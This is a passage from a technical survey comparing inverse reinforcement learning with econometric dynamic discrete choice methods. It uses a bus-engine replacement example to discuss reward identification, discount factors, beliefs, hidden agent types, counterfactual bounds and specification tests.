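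Some mistakes about the noise are harmless. If the analyst has the wrong noise scale, all rewards are off by the same factor and the best policy does not change. The analyst can even be wrong about the whole form of the noise. Suppose a manager makes the better choice 85% of the time, however much better it is, and the analyst assumes a softmax over the Q-values of an agent who plans without noise. The analyst infers that the better action's Q-value is always higher by log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. This number does not reflect how much better the action is, but the inferred reward still makes the right actions optimal in the original environment. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes this softmax will infer such a reward whenever the agent takes the best actions more often than any others.

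A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. If the analyst assumes 0.89 and the truth is 0.9, a reward can include any shaping term calculated with 0.89 and still appear to fit. These terms do not fully cancel at 0.9, and a large h can make the remainder arbitrarily large. With h(g) = −500 and h(w) = 0, the analyst's reward contains an unintended bonus of 5 whenever the next engine is good. An agent trained on this reward with the true discount factor would replace 48% of good engines and 99% of worn ones, compared with 10% and 50% in the data.

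The example depends on an unusual choice of h, which a normalization would exclude. If the analyst correctly fixes the reward of replacing at zero, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 lowers the estimated reward of keeping a worn engine only from 1.448 to 1.432, and even assuming 0.8 lowers it only to 1.288. Skalse and Abate's negative result concerns the worst reward an algorithm might return when nothing restricts its choice within the set, so it is less worrying for an analyst who has a credible reference action.

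Econometricians have long studied misspecified models. In 1982 Halbert White showed that maximum likelihood estimates of such a model converge to the parameters whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This result does not establish whether the estimates are good enough for choosing a policy. Skalse and Abate added a definition of acceptable error based on the decisions it leads to, and asked which mistakes in the assumed model of behavior keep the error within that limit.

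### Experiments that the learner designs

An analyst who can choose the environments can make them differ enough for identification. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that a learner that can give an exactly optimal agent any transition probabilities can determine a state-only reward up to its level and unit, which is the most that is theoretically possible. This takes only a logarithmic number of experiments.

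A simplified design shows why so few experiments are enough. Suppose the learner has already found the best and worst states and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. In every other state s, it offers the agent two actions. One keeps the agent in s permanently. The other leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The agent stays if r(s) is greater than p and leaves if it is smaller. If the learner starts with p = 0.5 and then always sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves the range in which r(s) can lie, so ten experiments narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The learner can use a different p in each state, so each experiment narrows the range for all of these states at once.

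Economists and psychologists have long measured utility by asking people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a well-known menu of ten lottery choices in 2002 that measures attitudes to risk. Amin and Singh added a way to build the gambles into the transitions of a decision process, so that the learner can observe many choices in a single policy, and a proof of how many experiments the learner needs.

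Learners can rarely choose the transition dynamics freely, so Amin and Singh also considered a fixed list of environments and showed that choosing the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible sequence. In 2017 they and Nan Jiang studied an assistant that works for a person on a series of tasks and sees a demonstration only when its own behavior was worse than the person expected. Even if an opponent picks the tasks, the number of demonstrations is at most of order d² times a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of unknown reward parameters. Later work on environment design, including the method of Villin and colleagues, aims to learn rewards that transfer to other environments as well as to identify the reward.

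*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) considers a learner who acts alongside the agent, so the learner's policy changes the transitions that the agent faces. It proves that for any true reward there are transition probabilities under which observing the agent's response to one learner policy determines the reward up to its level and unit. The proof uses the true reward to choose these probabilities, so a learner who doesn't know the reward cannot follow the proof to find them.

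The number of environments needed to identify the reward depends on how noisy the agent's choices are. Two value-distinguishing environments are enough for a softmax agent, because its choice probabilities show how much better one option is than another. An exactly optimal agent's choices show only which option is better, so the learner usually has to narrow down the reward gradually over a series of environments.

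The contrast is clearest in experiments that pay the agent a known bonus without changing the transitions. Suppose replacement costs 5, running a worn engine costs 2.5 more than running a good one, and the manager never makes mistakes. If head office pays a gradually increasing bonus for keeping worn engines, he will switch from replacing them to keeping them when the bonus passes 0.60. This is the gap A(w,K), which his original choices did not reveal. A softmax manager's choices reveal the corresponding gap without any bonus, so his response to a bonus is already predictable and adds no information about the reward except the dollar value of one unit. Liu and Lin make the same point about games, where subsidies and transfers do not count as a second set of transition probabilities.

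Field experiments in economics resemble these bonus experiments, because governments can change payments more easily than they can change how the world works. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a dynamic model of schooling in Mexico without the families who received a new school subsidy, then compared the model's predictions with what those families did. They used the experiment to check a model they had identified by other means, and did not choose its design to learn as much as possible about preferences.

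### How much data the whole set requires

An exactly optimal expert's choices alone never determine a single reward, so one line of research estimates the whole set of compatible rewards. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues was the first to analyze how many observations this takes when the learner collects its own data. That paper also analyzes how errors in estimating the expert's policy and the transition probabilities affect an agent that uses the reward in another environment.

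Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data any method would need to estimate the set of rewards compatible with the expert's behavior. The horizon H is finite, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from period to period, and the learner can query the expert and the environment in any state. They measure error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either the true or the estimated set to the closest reward in the other. A small distance means that every compatible reward has a close match in the estimated set, and that the estimated set contains no rewards that are far from compatible.

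They prove that to get this distance below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, any method needs a number of samples of order

(H³|S||A|/ε²) (log(1/δ) + |S|)

in the hardest problems. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the requirement, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. The second |S| makes large problems expensive, since the requirement grows with the square of the number of states once there are many of them.

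The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that similar problems have similar sets. Let ρ be the largest combined error in the transition probabilities and in the record of which actions the expert takes, weighted by the number of periods left. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). If the bus company has ten periods left and the analyst puts the chance that a good engine stays good at 0.49 instead of 0.5, ρ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.33. If the analyst misses an action that the expert sometimes takes in the first period, ρ is at least 10 and the bound is at least 1.8, which is almost uninformative because no two rewards can be more than 2 apart. The record only needs to show whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often, because an optimal agent takes only optimal actions.

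Restrictions that narrow the set can destroy this stability. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the reward depends only on the state. One action leads to state A with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to state B, while the other leads to each with probability exactly one half. If the expert chooses the first action, A must be at least as good as B. An analyst who estimates that action's probability of reaching A as slightly below one half would conclude that B is at least as good as A. If the true rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B, the closest pair in the estimated set is 0 and 0, however small the estimation error. If the reward could also depend on the action, a tiny adjustment to the chosen action's reward would offset the error. The same instability arises if the reward must stay constant over time, or if the best action must be better than the others by a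 minimum margin. State-only and time-constant rewards are among the restrictions that help to identify the reward of a softmax agent.

Econometricians already had general methods for estimating sets of parameters, which Victor Chernozhukov, Han Hong and Elie Tamer published in 2007 with convergence results in the same Hausdorff distance. Those results concern large samples and do not show how the required number of observations depends on the horizon or the number of states. Machine learning added these explicit rates and a proof that no method can do better. The rates assume that the researcher can sample the agent's choice in any state, such as Harold Zurcher's decision at any mileage, which few economists can do.

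Recorded data alone may lack some states and actions, and the set of compatible rewards then depends on transition probabilities that can't be estimated. Work from 2024, reviewed in *Reward Compatibility*, therefore estimates two other sets, one inside the compatible set and one containing it, and shows that these are the tightest such data allow.

Even seeing every relevant state once can require many demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that the chance of missing at least one state that the expert visits is at most |S|(1 − p)ᴺ, where |S| is the number of states, N is the number of demonstrations, and p is the smallest probability, across the states the expert visits, that a single demonstration includes that state. With 20 states and p = 0.01, about 600 demonstrations are enough to see them all with 95%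 confidence.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) study how observing worse agents can shrink the set of possible rewards. Suppose a trainee at the bus company never replaces worn engines, and the analyst knows that, starting from a worn engine, this loses at most 2 in total compared with the best policy. The extra running cost x is then at most 0.379c + 0.2. If the replacement cost c is 5, x must lie between 1.90 and 2.10, whereas the expert's behavior alone gave no upper limit.

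A limit of 2 is meaningful only if the unit of reward is fixed. The 2026 paper fixes it by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but allows a reward that is equal for all states and actions, which also makes every policy optimal.

Training an agent requires choosing one reward from the set. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses a few demonstrations of a poor policy and chooses the reward under which the expert outperforms that policy by the most, which rules out constant rewards, including zero. The 2025 paper on centroids takes the average reward over a bounded part of the set. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average performance across the rewards in that part.

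Recent work also covers noisy agents. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies games between players who receive an entropy bonus and bounds the Hausdorff distance between the true set of rewards and a confidence set. The players' values depend on known features, and estimation needs more samples when these features are nearly redundant, as it does in econometric models with nearly collinear variables.

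The larger obstacle is the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) write in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the set can handle large state spaces. They show that the set can't be estimated efficiently even when the rewards and transitions have linear structure. They instead score each candidate reward by how much worse the expert does under it than the best policy. With linear structure, the amount of data this takes does not depend on the number of states.

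## Econometric tools that inverse reinforcement learning uses little

Machine learning researchers have worked out how much data it takes to estimate a reward. Econometricians have done more to question the assumptions behind the estimate, such as correct beliefs, identical agents, Gumbel shocks and a known discount factor. They have tools for relaxing or testing each assumption, and inverse reinforcement learning researchers have adopted some of these tools more than others. Bounds on counterfactuals could change the predictions of inverse reinforcement learning the most, followed by tools for beliefs and for hidden differences between agents. Tools for the shock distribution and discount factor come next, because getting either wrong often affects the learned reward more than the predictions. Better confidence intervals come last because they show how precise an estimate is without changing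 what it estimates.

### Bounds on counterfactual predictions

Choices in one environment rarely identify behavior in another, so an analyst who reports a single prediction has relied on some normalization, perhaps without noticing. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead calculate the range of possible predictions. The observed choices leave the reward of a reference action undetermined in each state. For any guess at these rewards, the analyst can calculate the other rewards and solve the model for the new environment. The bounds are the smallest and largest predictions over all guesses that satisfy the restrictions the analyst is willing to defend.

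The analyst can do this by hand for the engine. Suppose the company wants to know what share of worn engines its manager would replace at the hilly depot, where a good engine always wears out if he keeps it. The company has data only from the first depot, where he replaces 50% of worn engines. Each row of the table adds one restriction to those in the rows above.

| Restriction | Share of worn engines replaced |
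|---|---|
| None | 0–100% |
| Running a worn engine pays no more than running a good one | 0–57% |
| Replacing a worn engine pays no more today than keeping it | 0–50% |
| The rewards for replacing a good and a worn engine differ by at most 1 | 32–46% |
| These two rewards are equal | 39% |

Without restrictions, we can learn nothing about the change from the data. The restriction in the third row is enough to determine the direction of the change, because it implies that a good engine is worth more to the manager than a worn one, and faster wear reduces that advantage. Few people would dispute this restriction, but many might dispute the assumption needed to get the exact figure of 39%.

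With two states, only one unknown number matters. With hundreds of states, the analyst has to search over hundreds of unknowns and solve the agent's problem at each step, so Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also develop algorithms for large problems. Their confidence intervals remain valid whether the restrictions leave a wide range or almost a single value. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, shows that the bounds are sharp, meaning the same data and restrictions cannot justify narrower ones. In the empirical application, to Colombian manufacturing plants that decide whether to export, the ranges shrink as the analyst adds restrictions. *Supplement to “Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”* (2024) extends the method to an unknown discount factor and an unknown shock distribution.

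Bounds are even more useful when several agents interact. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, notes that in games even the effect of adding known amounts to the rewards is not identified, because a subsidy to one firm also changes its rivals' behavior. It suggests addressing this with bounds or with data on the prices of acquired firms.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has bounds, but they mostly serve a different purpose from those in econometrics. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, for example, showed in 2018 how to use a Bayesian posterior over rewards to bound, with high probability, the loss from a policy that a robot might use. More data do not help such a posterior distinguish between observationally equivalent rewards, so any precision there comes from the prior and can be falsely reassuring. Methods that estimate the whole set of compatible rewards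 avoid this problem, but they usually let the reward take any value within a fixed range. They seem to make little use of restrictions such as "wear does not make an engine cheaper to run", although designers often know such things about a task.

### What the agent believes

The agent acts on the transition probabilities it believes in, and the analyst usually assumes that these are the true ones. Suppose the manager thinks that a good engine he keeps will wear out with probability q, and that replacing has reward zero. A good engine is then worth log 5 ≈ 1.61 more to him than a worn one, and the equation for keeping a good engine becomes

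2.20 = r(g,K) − 0.9 × q × 1.61

The choices determine only this combination of reward and belief. The reward is 2.92 if the manager believes the true q of 0.5, but 2.49 if the manager is an optimist who believes q is 0.2.

Once the optimist sees the company's wear records and learns that good engines don't last as long as he thought, he replaces 40.5% of worn engines instead of 50%, and 12.4% of good ones instead of 10%. An analyst who assumes his beliefs were already correct would predict no change. This error is smaller than the widest range in the table of bounds but harder to notice, because choices from one environment fit either belief equally well, and some mistaken beliefs also pass the test that compares two depots.

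Economists have tried several ways to learn what decision-makers believe, and the most direct is to ask them. Charles Manski argued in 2004 that researchers should measure expectations with surveys instead of assuming them, and Wilbert van der Klaauw showed in 2012 how to use the answers in estimating dynamic choice models. If the manager puts the probability at one in five, the analyst can use 0.2 in the equation. In 2021, Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao proved that, under additional assumptions, choices alone can identify both preferences and subjective beliefs.

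Another way is to study people whose reward is known. If accounts showed that r(g,K) is 2.49, the equation would give q = 0.2. Professional tennis comes close, because a server presumably wants to win. In 2025, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong published a study of whether servers aim to the receiver's left, right or body. A server who mixes these directions optimally must have the same chance of winning the game with each one, a hypothesis they rejected. Using dynamic programming, they also found strategies that would give most elite servers a significantly better chance of winning than the ones those servers use. An analyst who takes the reward as known can interpret the difference as evidence about the servers' beliefs. If the assumed reward is wrong, however, this interpretation may be wrong too. For example, a player who is protecting a sore shoulder might appear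 to have mistaken beliefs.

Machine learning researchers have used the same idea. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's beliefs about how a system responds to their actions, then used those beliefs to infer what people wanted in other tasks. They tested the method in simulations and with 12 participants. Michael Herman and colleagues had estimated rewards and transition probabilities together in 2016. In 2023, Ran Wei and colleagues estimated rewards together with the expert's beliefs about transitions, using a prior that can favor accurate beliefs. A prior that does so partly replaces the rational expectations assumption in econometrics, but allows the expert's beliefs to be wrong.

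A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, also from 2018, shows why some outside information is necessary. From a policy alone, one cannot separate an agent's reward from the way it plans, even by preferring simpler explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning has both methods and warnings about beliefs, but it makes less use of survey data and of theorems that list which extra facts would be enough.

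### Agents with different rewards

Demonstrations often come from many people, and fitting one reward to all of them can produce a reward that none of them has. Suppose two managers each look after half of the company's buses, and the records don't show who made which decision. Both replace 10% of good engines. The first replaces 90% of worn engines and the second only 10%. With the reward of replacing fixed at zero, their choices imply the following:

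| | Worn engines replaced | Extra reward from running a good engine instead of a worn one |
|---|---|---|
| First manager | 90% | 3.41 |
| Second manager | 10% | 0 |
| Pooled records | 33% | 0.96 |

The pooled replacement rate is below the average of 90% and 10%, because the second manager leaves worn engines in service and so accounts for 71% of the records on worn engines. The pooled reward is also well below the average of the two true rewards.

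The pooled model's predictions are also inaccurate, even in the original environment. If head office offers a one-off subsidy of 0.5 for replacing a worn engine, the model predicts that the share replaced will rise from 33% to 45%, but the true figure is 38%. In the pooled model, a typical manager is fairly close to indifferent, so a small subsidy changes many decisions. The actual managers have strong and opposite inclinations, so the subsidy changes few of their decisions.

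Unlike mistaken beliefs, hidden types can be detected in the data. If there were only one type, knowing that a manager kept a worn engine last period would not help predict whether the manager replaces it now. But a manager who has just kept a worn engine is probably of the second type, so only 13.5% of these engines are replaced in the next period.

Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu turned this into an identification theorem in 2009. In a simple example, two types of people repeatedly face the same yes-or-no choice. The three unknowns are the share of the first type and each type's probability of saying yes. Observing each person twice gives only two free numbers, because the shares of people who say yes zero, one and two times sum to 1. Observing each person three times gives three. Kasahara and Shimotsu showed that three periods can also be enough in dynamic models if all types face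 the same transition probabilities, the state takes at least as many values as there are types, and the types respond differently enough to changes in the state. If past choices also affect current ones, six periods can be enough.

Inverse reinforcement learning has had methods for this problem since 2011, when Monica Babeş and colleagues grouped demonstrations by intention. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group each demonstration belongs to and fitting one reward per group. In the same year, Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller published an econometric method that combines this alternation, known as expectation maximization, with the Hotz–Miller inversion. In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim removed the need to fix the number of groups in advance. Later models allow a single animal to switch between intentions during an experiment.

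Both fields have used these algorithms for a long time, and the gap between them is smaller than for bounds. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually don't check whether the demonstrations can determine the groups. An algorithm set to find three clusters will return three, even when the data contain only one decision from each demonstrator.

### The distribution of the shocks

The Gumbel assumption turns a probability into a difference in Q. If the distribution is unknown, a replacement rate of 10% for good engines and 50% for worn ones shows that keeping is more attractive for good engines, but not by how much.

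Predictions then depend on how many decisions are close calls. With Gumbel shocks, a one-off subsidy of 0.5 for replacing worn engines raises the share replaced from 50% to 62%. If the manager always strongly prefers one option, the share stays at 50%. If he is nearly indifferent whenever he keeps a worn engine, he will replace almost all of them. The choices observed before the subsidy are consistent with all three cases.

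These distributions are extreme. Replacing the Gumbel shocks with normal shocks of the same variance changes the predictions little. For a permanent subsidy of 0.5, the predicted replacement rates under normal shocks are 14.5% for good engines and 56.8% for worn ones, compared with 14.3% and 57.6% under Gumbel shocks. The shock distribution therefore ranks below beliefs and hidden types here, although its worst case is just as bad.

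Economists have dealt with the problem in two ways. Some find the range of possible answers, as Andriy Norets and Xun Tang did for two-action models in 2014. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) also takes this approach, computing how far a prediction can move when the distribution differs from the assumed one by a limited amount. Others add information. Nicholas Buchholz, Matthew Shum and Haiqing Xu showed in 2021 that if the reward is known up to a few parameters, the data can identify the distribution in a two-action model under suitable conditions.

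Head office can also offer randomly chosen one-off bonuses for replacing worn engines. The share of engines replaced at each bonus then traces out the distribution of the shocks. This experiment is very informative if the analyst does not know that distribution, but it reveals almost nothing about a manager whose shocks are known to be Gumbel.

Machine learning researchers can change the assumed distribution of the shocks by replacing the entropy bonus with another penalty. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2002 that any well-behaved additive shocks produce the same choice probabilities as some such penalty, and Wonseok Jeon and colleagues developed inverse reinforcement learning for a broad class of penalties in 2021. The researcher still chooses the penalty rather than learning it from the data. Some popular penalties also give bad actions a probability of exactly zero, so researchers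 can no longer tell from the data how bad those actions are.

With more than two actions, independent Gumbel shocks can also make the model overstate the chance that an agent picks one of several similar options. Suppose the chance of replacing a worn engine is one half, and for one period a second workshop, identical to the first, also offers to replace it. The softmax treats this offer as a new option with its own shock, so the chance of replacement rises to two thirds. Econometricians usually handle similar options with nested models, which allow the shocks of those options to be correlated. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed the same problem in robotics by giving less weight to trajectories that resemble many others.

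### The discount factor

Once the reward of a reference action is fixed, each discount factor has a reward function that fits the data. In the engine example, with the reward for replacement set to zero, the reward for running a good engine exceeds the reward for running a worn one by 2.20 − 0.80β. The difference is 2.20 for a manager who ignores the future (β = 0) and 1.47 for one with β = 0.9.

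*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) examines a common argument for how to learn the discount factor β. If something changes an agent's future but not its current payoff, the agent's response should show how much it cares about the future. For example, patients on one American drug insurance plan paid 25% of their costs until total spending reached $2,510 in a year, and then all further costs until the total reached $5,726. A patient who cuts back shortly before the $2,510 threshold is evidently looking ahead.

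Formally, suppose that action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂, and the reference action a₀ has reward zero. Then

log [π(a|s₁)/π(a₀|s₁)] − log [π(a|s₂)/π(a₀|s₂)] = β × G(β)

where G(β) measures how much more action a improves the expected future, relative to a₀, in s₁ than in s₂. For any trial value of β, the analyst can calculate V from the choices, as with any reference action, and G from V. The discount factor is the only unknown.

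The 0.597 difference in log odds between the randomly assigned flat and hilly bus routes determined how much more a good engine is worth than a worn one, given β. If the reward of replacement is known to be zero, we can calculate from the replacement rates alone that a good engine is worth 1.33 more. The routes differ by 0.5 in the chance of wear, so 0.597 = β × 0.5 × 1.33, which gives β = 0.9.

The analyst can use the difference in log odds to learn β or to find out whether the reward of replacement varies with wear, but not both.

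The equation has a single solution here because replacing an engine erases its history, so G does not depend on β (a case of finite dependence). In general G does depend on β, and Abbring and Daljord show that the equation can then have several solutions. In an example with three states, the observed response of 0.04 fits both β = 0.34 and β = 0.95, because a large future difference with a low weight (0.34 × 0.118) produces about the same response as a small one with a high weight (0.95 × 0.042). The implied reward of the action is 0.08 if β is 0.34 and 0.28 if β is 0.95.

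Their main theorem states that the discount factors that solve the equation are isolated points, and that there are finitely many if the analyst rules out values arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem requires either a nonzero response or a future difference that would matter to an agent with a discount factor just above zero. If the effects of a choice disappear after the agent takes the reference action ρ times in a row, there are at most ρ solutions. Magnac and Thesmar's result, which applied researchers had often cited for a single solution, restricts a more complicated quantity than the reward.

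Other knowledge about the reward can rule out some of the solutions. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) assume, for example, that profits rise with demand, or that they rise at a decreasing rate. They also note that most empirical studies fix the yearly discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, while several that estimated it found values below 0.9. All of these results assume that the shock distribution is known. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if the distribution is almost unrestricted, every discount factor from 0 to 1 remains possible.

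How much a wrong value matters depends on the question. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, reanalyzed 731 episodes in which employed Americans fell ill in 1987 and decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They fixed the reward of working without seeing a doctor at zero and repeated the analysis with three daily discount factors:

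| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of staying home without seeing a doctor, when the illness starts | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Change in discounted doctor visits if none are allowed in the first three days | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |

The estimated reward increases almost fivefold, while the prediction barely changes. The engine example is similar. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the manager ignores the future would predict that a permanent subsidy of 0.5 raises the replacement of worn engines to 62%, instead of the correct 58%.

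Responses to announced changes, however, depend on how much the manager values the future. If head office promises the subsidy for next period only, a manager with β = 0.9 postpones some work and replaces 45% of worn engines now instead of 50%, while a manager who ignores the future keeps the same replacement rate.

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly takes the discount factor as given. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus do so explicitly, citing Abbring and Daljord for the reason. Exceptions include work by Yao and colleagues on experts with different planning horizons and a 2021 method by Babatunde Giwa and Chi-Guhn Lee that estimates the factor from demonstrations. Yiqing Xu, Finale Doshi-Velez and David Hsu found that a factor below the true one can produce better policies when demonstrations are scarce, because it limits overfitting. That is a good reason to choose a low value when training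 an imitator, but a value chosen this way is not an estimate of the demonstrator's patience.

### Confidence intervals

Classical econometric models have few parameters, and standard formulas give their confidence intervals. Neural networks and other flexible methods don't assume a restrictive formula for the reward, but their errors shrink more slowly as the data grow, and techniques that prevent overfitting introduce bias. A confidence interval computed without correcting for this bias can be centered on the wrong value.

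Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus adapt a solution from semiparametric statistics, which econometricians had already applied to dynamic choice models with simple reward formulas. They start from the fact that log π(a|s) can stand in for the reward when an analyst compares policies in the original environment. To estimate the value of a policy μ under this reward, they first estimate π, Q and V and average V over the starting states. They then add the average, over all observed transitions, of

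ρ(s) {w [log π(a|s) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a)] + w − 1}, where w = μ(a|s)/π(a|s)

The weight ρ(s) adjusts for how often μ visits each state compared with the data. The term in square brackets averages to zero if Q is right and otherwise measures the error in Q. The part w − 1 averages to zero if π is right. If the estimate of π is too high for some action, the stand-in reward is also too high, but w is too low by about the amount needed to offset it.

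After the correction, the remaining error consists of products and squares of the original errors. If two estimates are each off by 0.1, the product of their errors is 0.01. The flexible estimates can therefore converge fairly slowly and still give valid confidence intervals. In large samples, the method also reaches the smallest variance possible without further assumptions.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent who adapts to a change. Across all sample sizes, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% to 97% of runs, and coverage was lowest with 2,500 trajectories.

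They also reused the contraception data from Hotz and Miller (1993), which cover 2,104 couples. At a discount factor of 0.9, removing sterilization as an option would change discounted births by only −0.006 (interval −0.018 to 0.006), because most of the couples would switch to temporary methods.

The estimated value of the agents' choices rises when they lose an option, by 0.38 for the patients and 0.35 for the couples. Because this measure leaves out the preference shocks, the increase does not show that either group is better off. The ban on replacing good engines also raises the value without shocks, by 1.05 for a manager who starts with a good engine, but it lowers his total value by 0.57.

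This is the clearest case of inverse reinforcement learning adopting an econometric tool, and a single framework covers both fields. The intervals reflect only sampling error. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus take the discount factor, the Gumbel shocks and correct beliefs as given, and leave other shock distributions to future work.

### Specification tests

A model with as many free rewards as the data can determine fits any policy, so its fit is not evidence that it is right. Restrictions beyond those needed to determine the rewards are overidentifying, and an analyst can test them. Lars Peter Hansen gave the general method in 1982. The analyst chooses the parameters that come closest to satisfying all the restrictions, then checks whether the remaining discrepancy is larger than sampling error would explain.

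For example, when an analyst mistakes the two randomly assigned bus routes for permanent environments, the leftover restriction fails because its two sides differ by 4.8. With 1,000 observations for each route and engine condition, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2, so the test clearly rejects the assumption that the routes are permanent. With 100 observations, the standard error is 3.8, and the analyst would probably miss the mistake.

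Exclusion restrictions on the discount factor are also testable. If the analyst assumes that running a good engine gives the same reward as running a worn one, the equation for the engine gives β = 2.73, which is impossible. With only two states, equal rewards would make the manager treat good and worn engines alike, but he doesn't. Abbring and Daljord point out that Rust's estimation method typically keeps β between 0 and 1, so an analyst who uses only that method may never see an impossible value like this one.

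Inverse reinforcement learning often imposes many more restrictions than this. With 16 states and 4 actions, for example, a state-only reward leaves 33 testable restrictions, because 48 comparisons between actions depend on only 15 differences in value. Rather than test these restrictions, researchers usually check whether the learned reward produces good behavior or predicts held-out demonstrations. Those checks suit imitation, but the reward log π(a|s) also passes them in the original environment, whatever the agent's true reward is.
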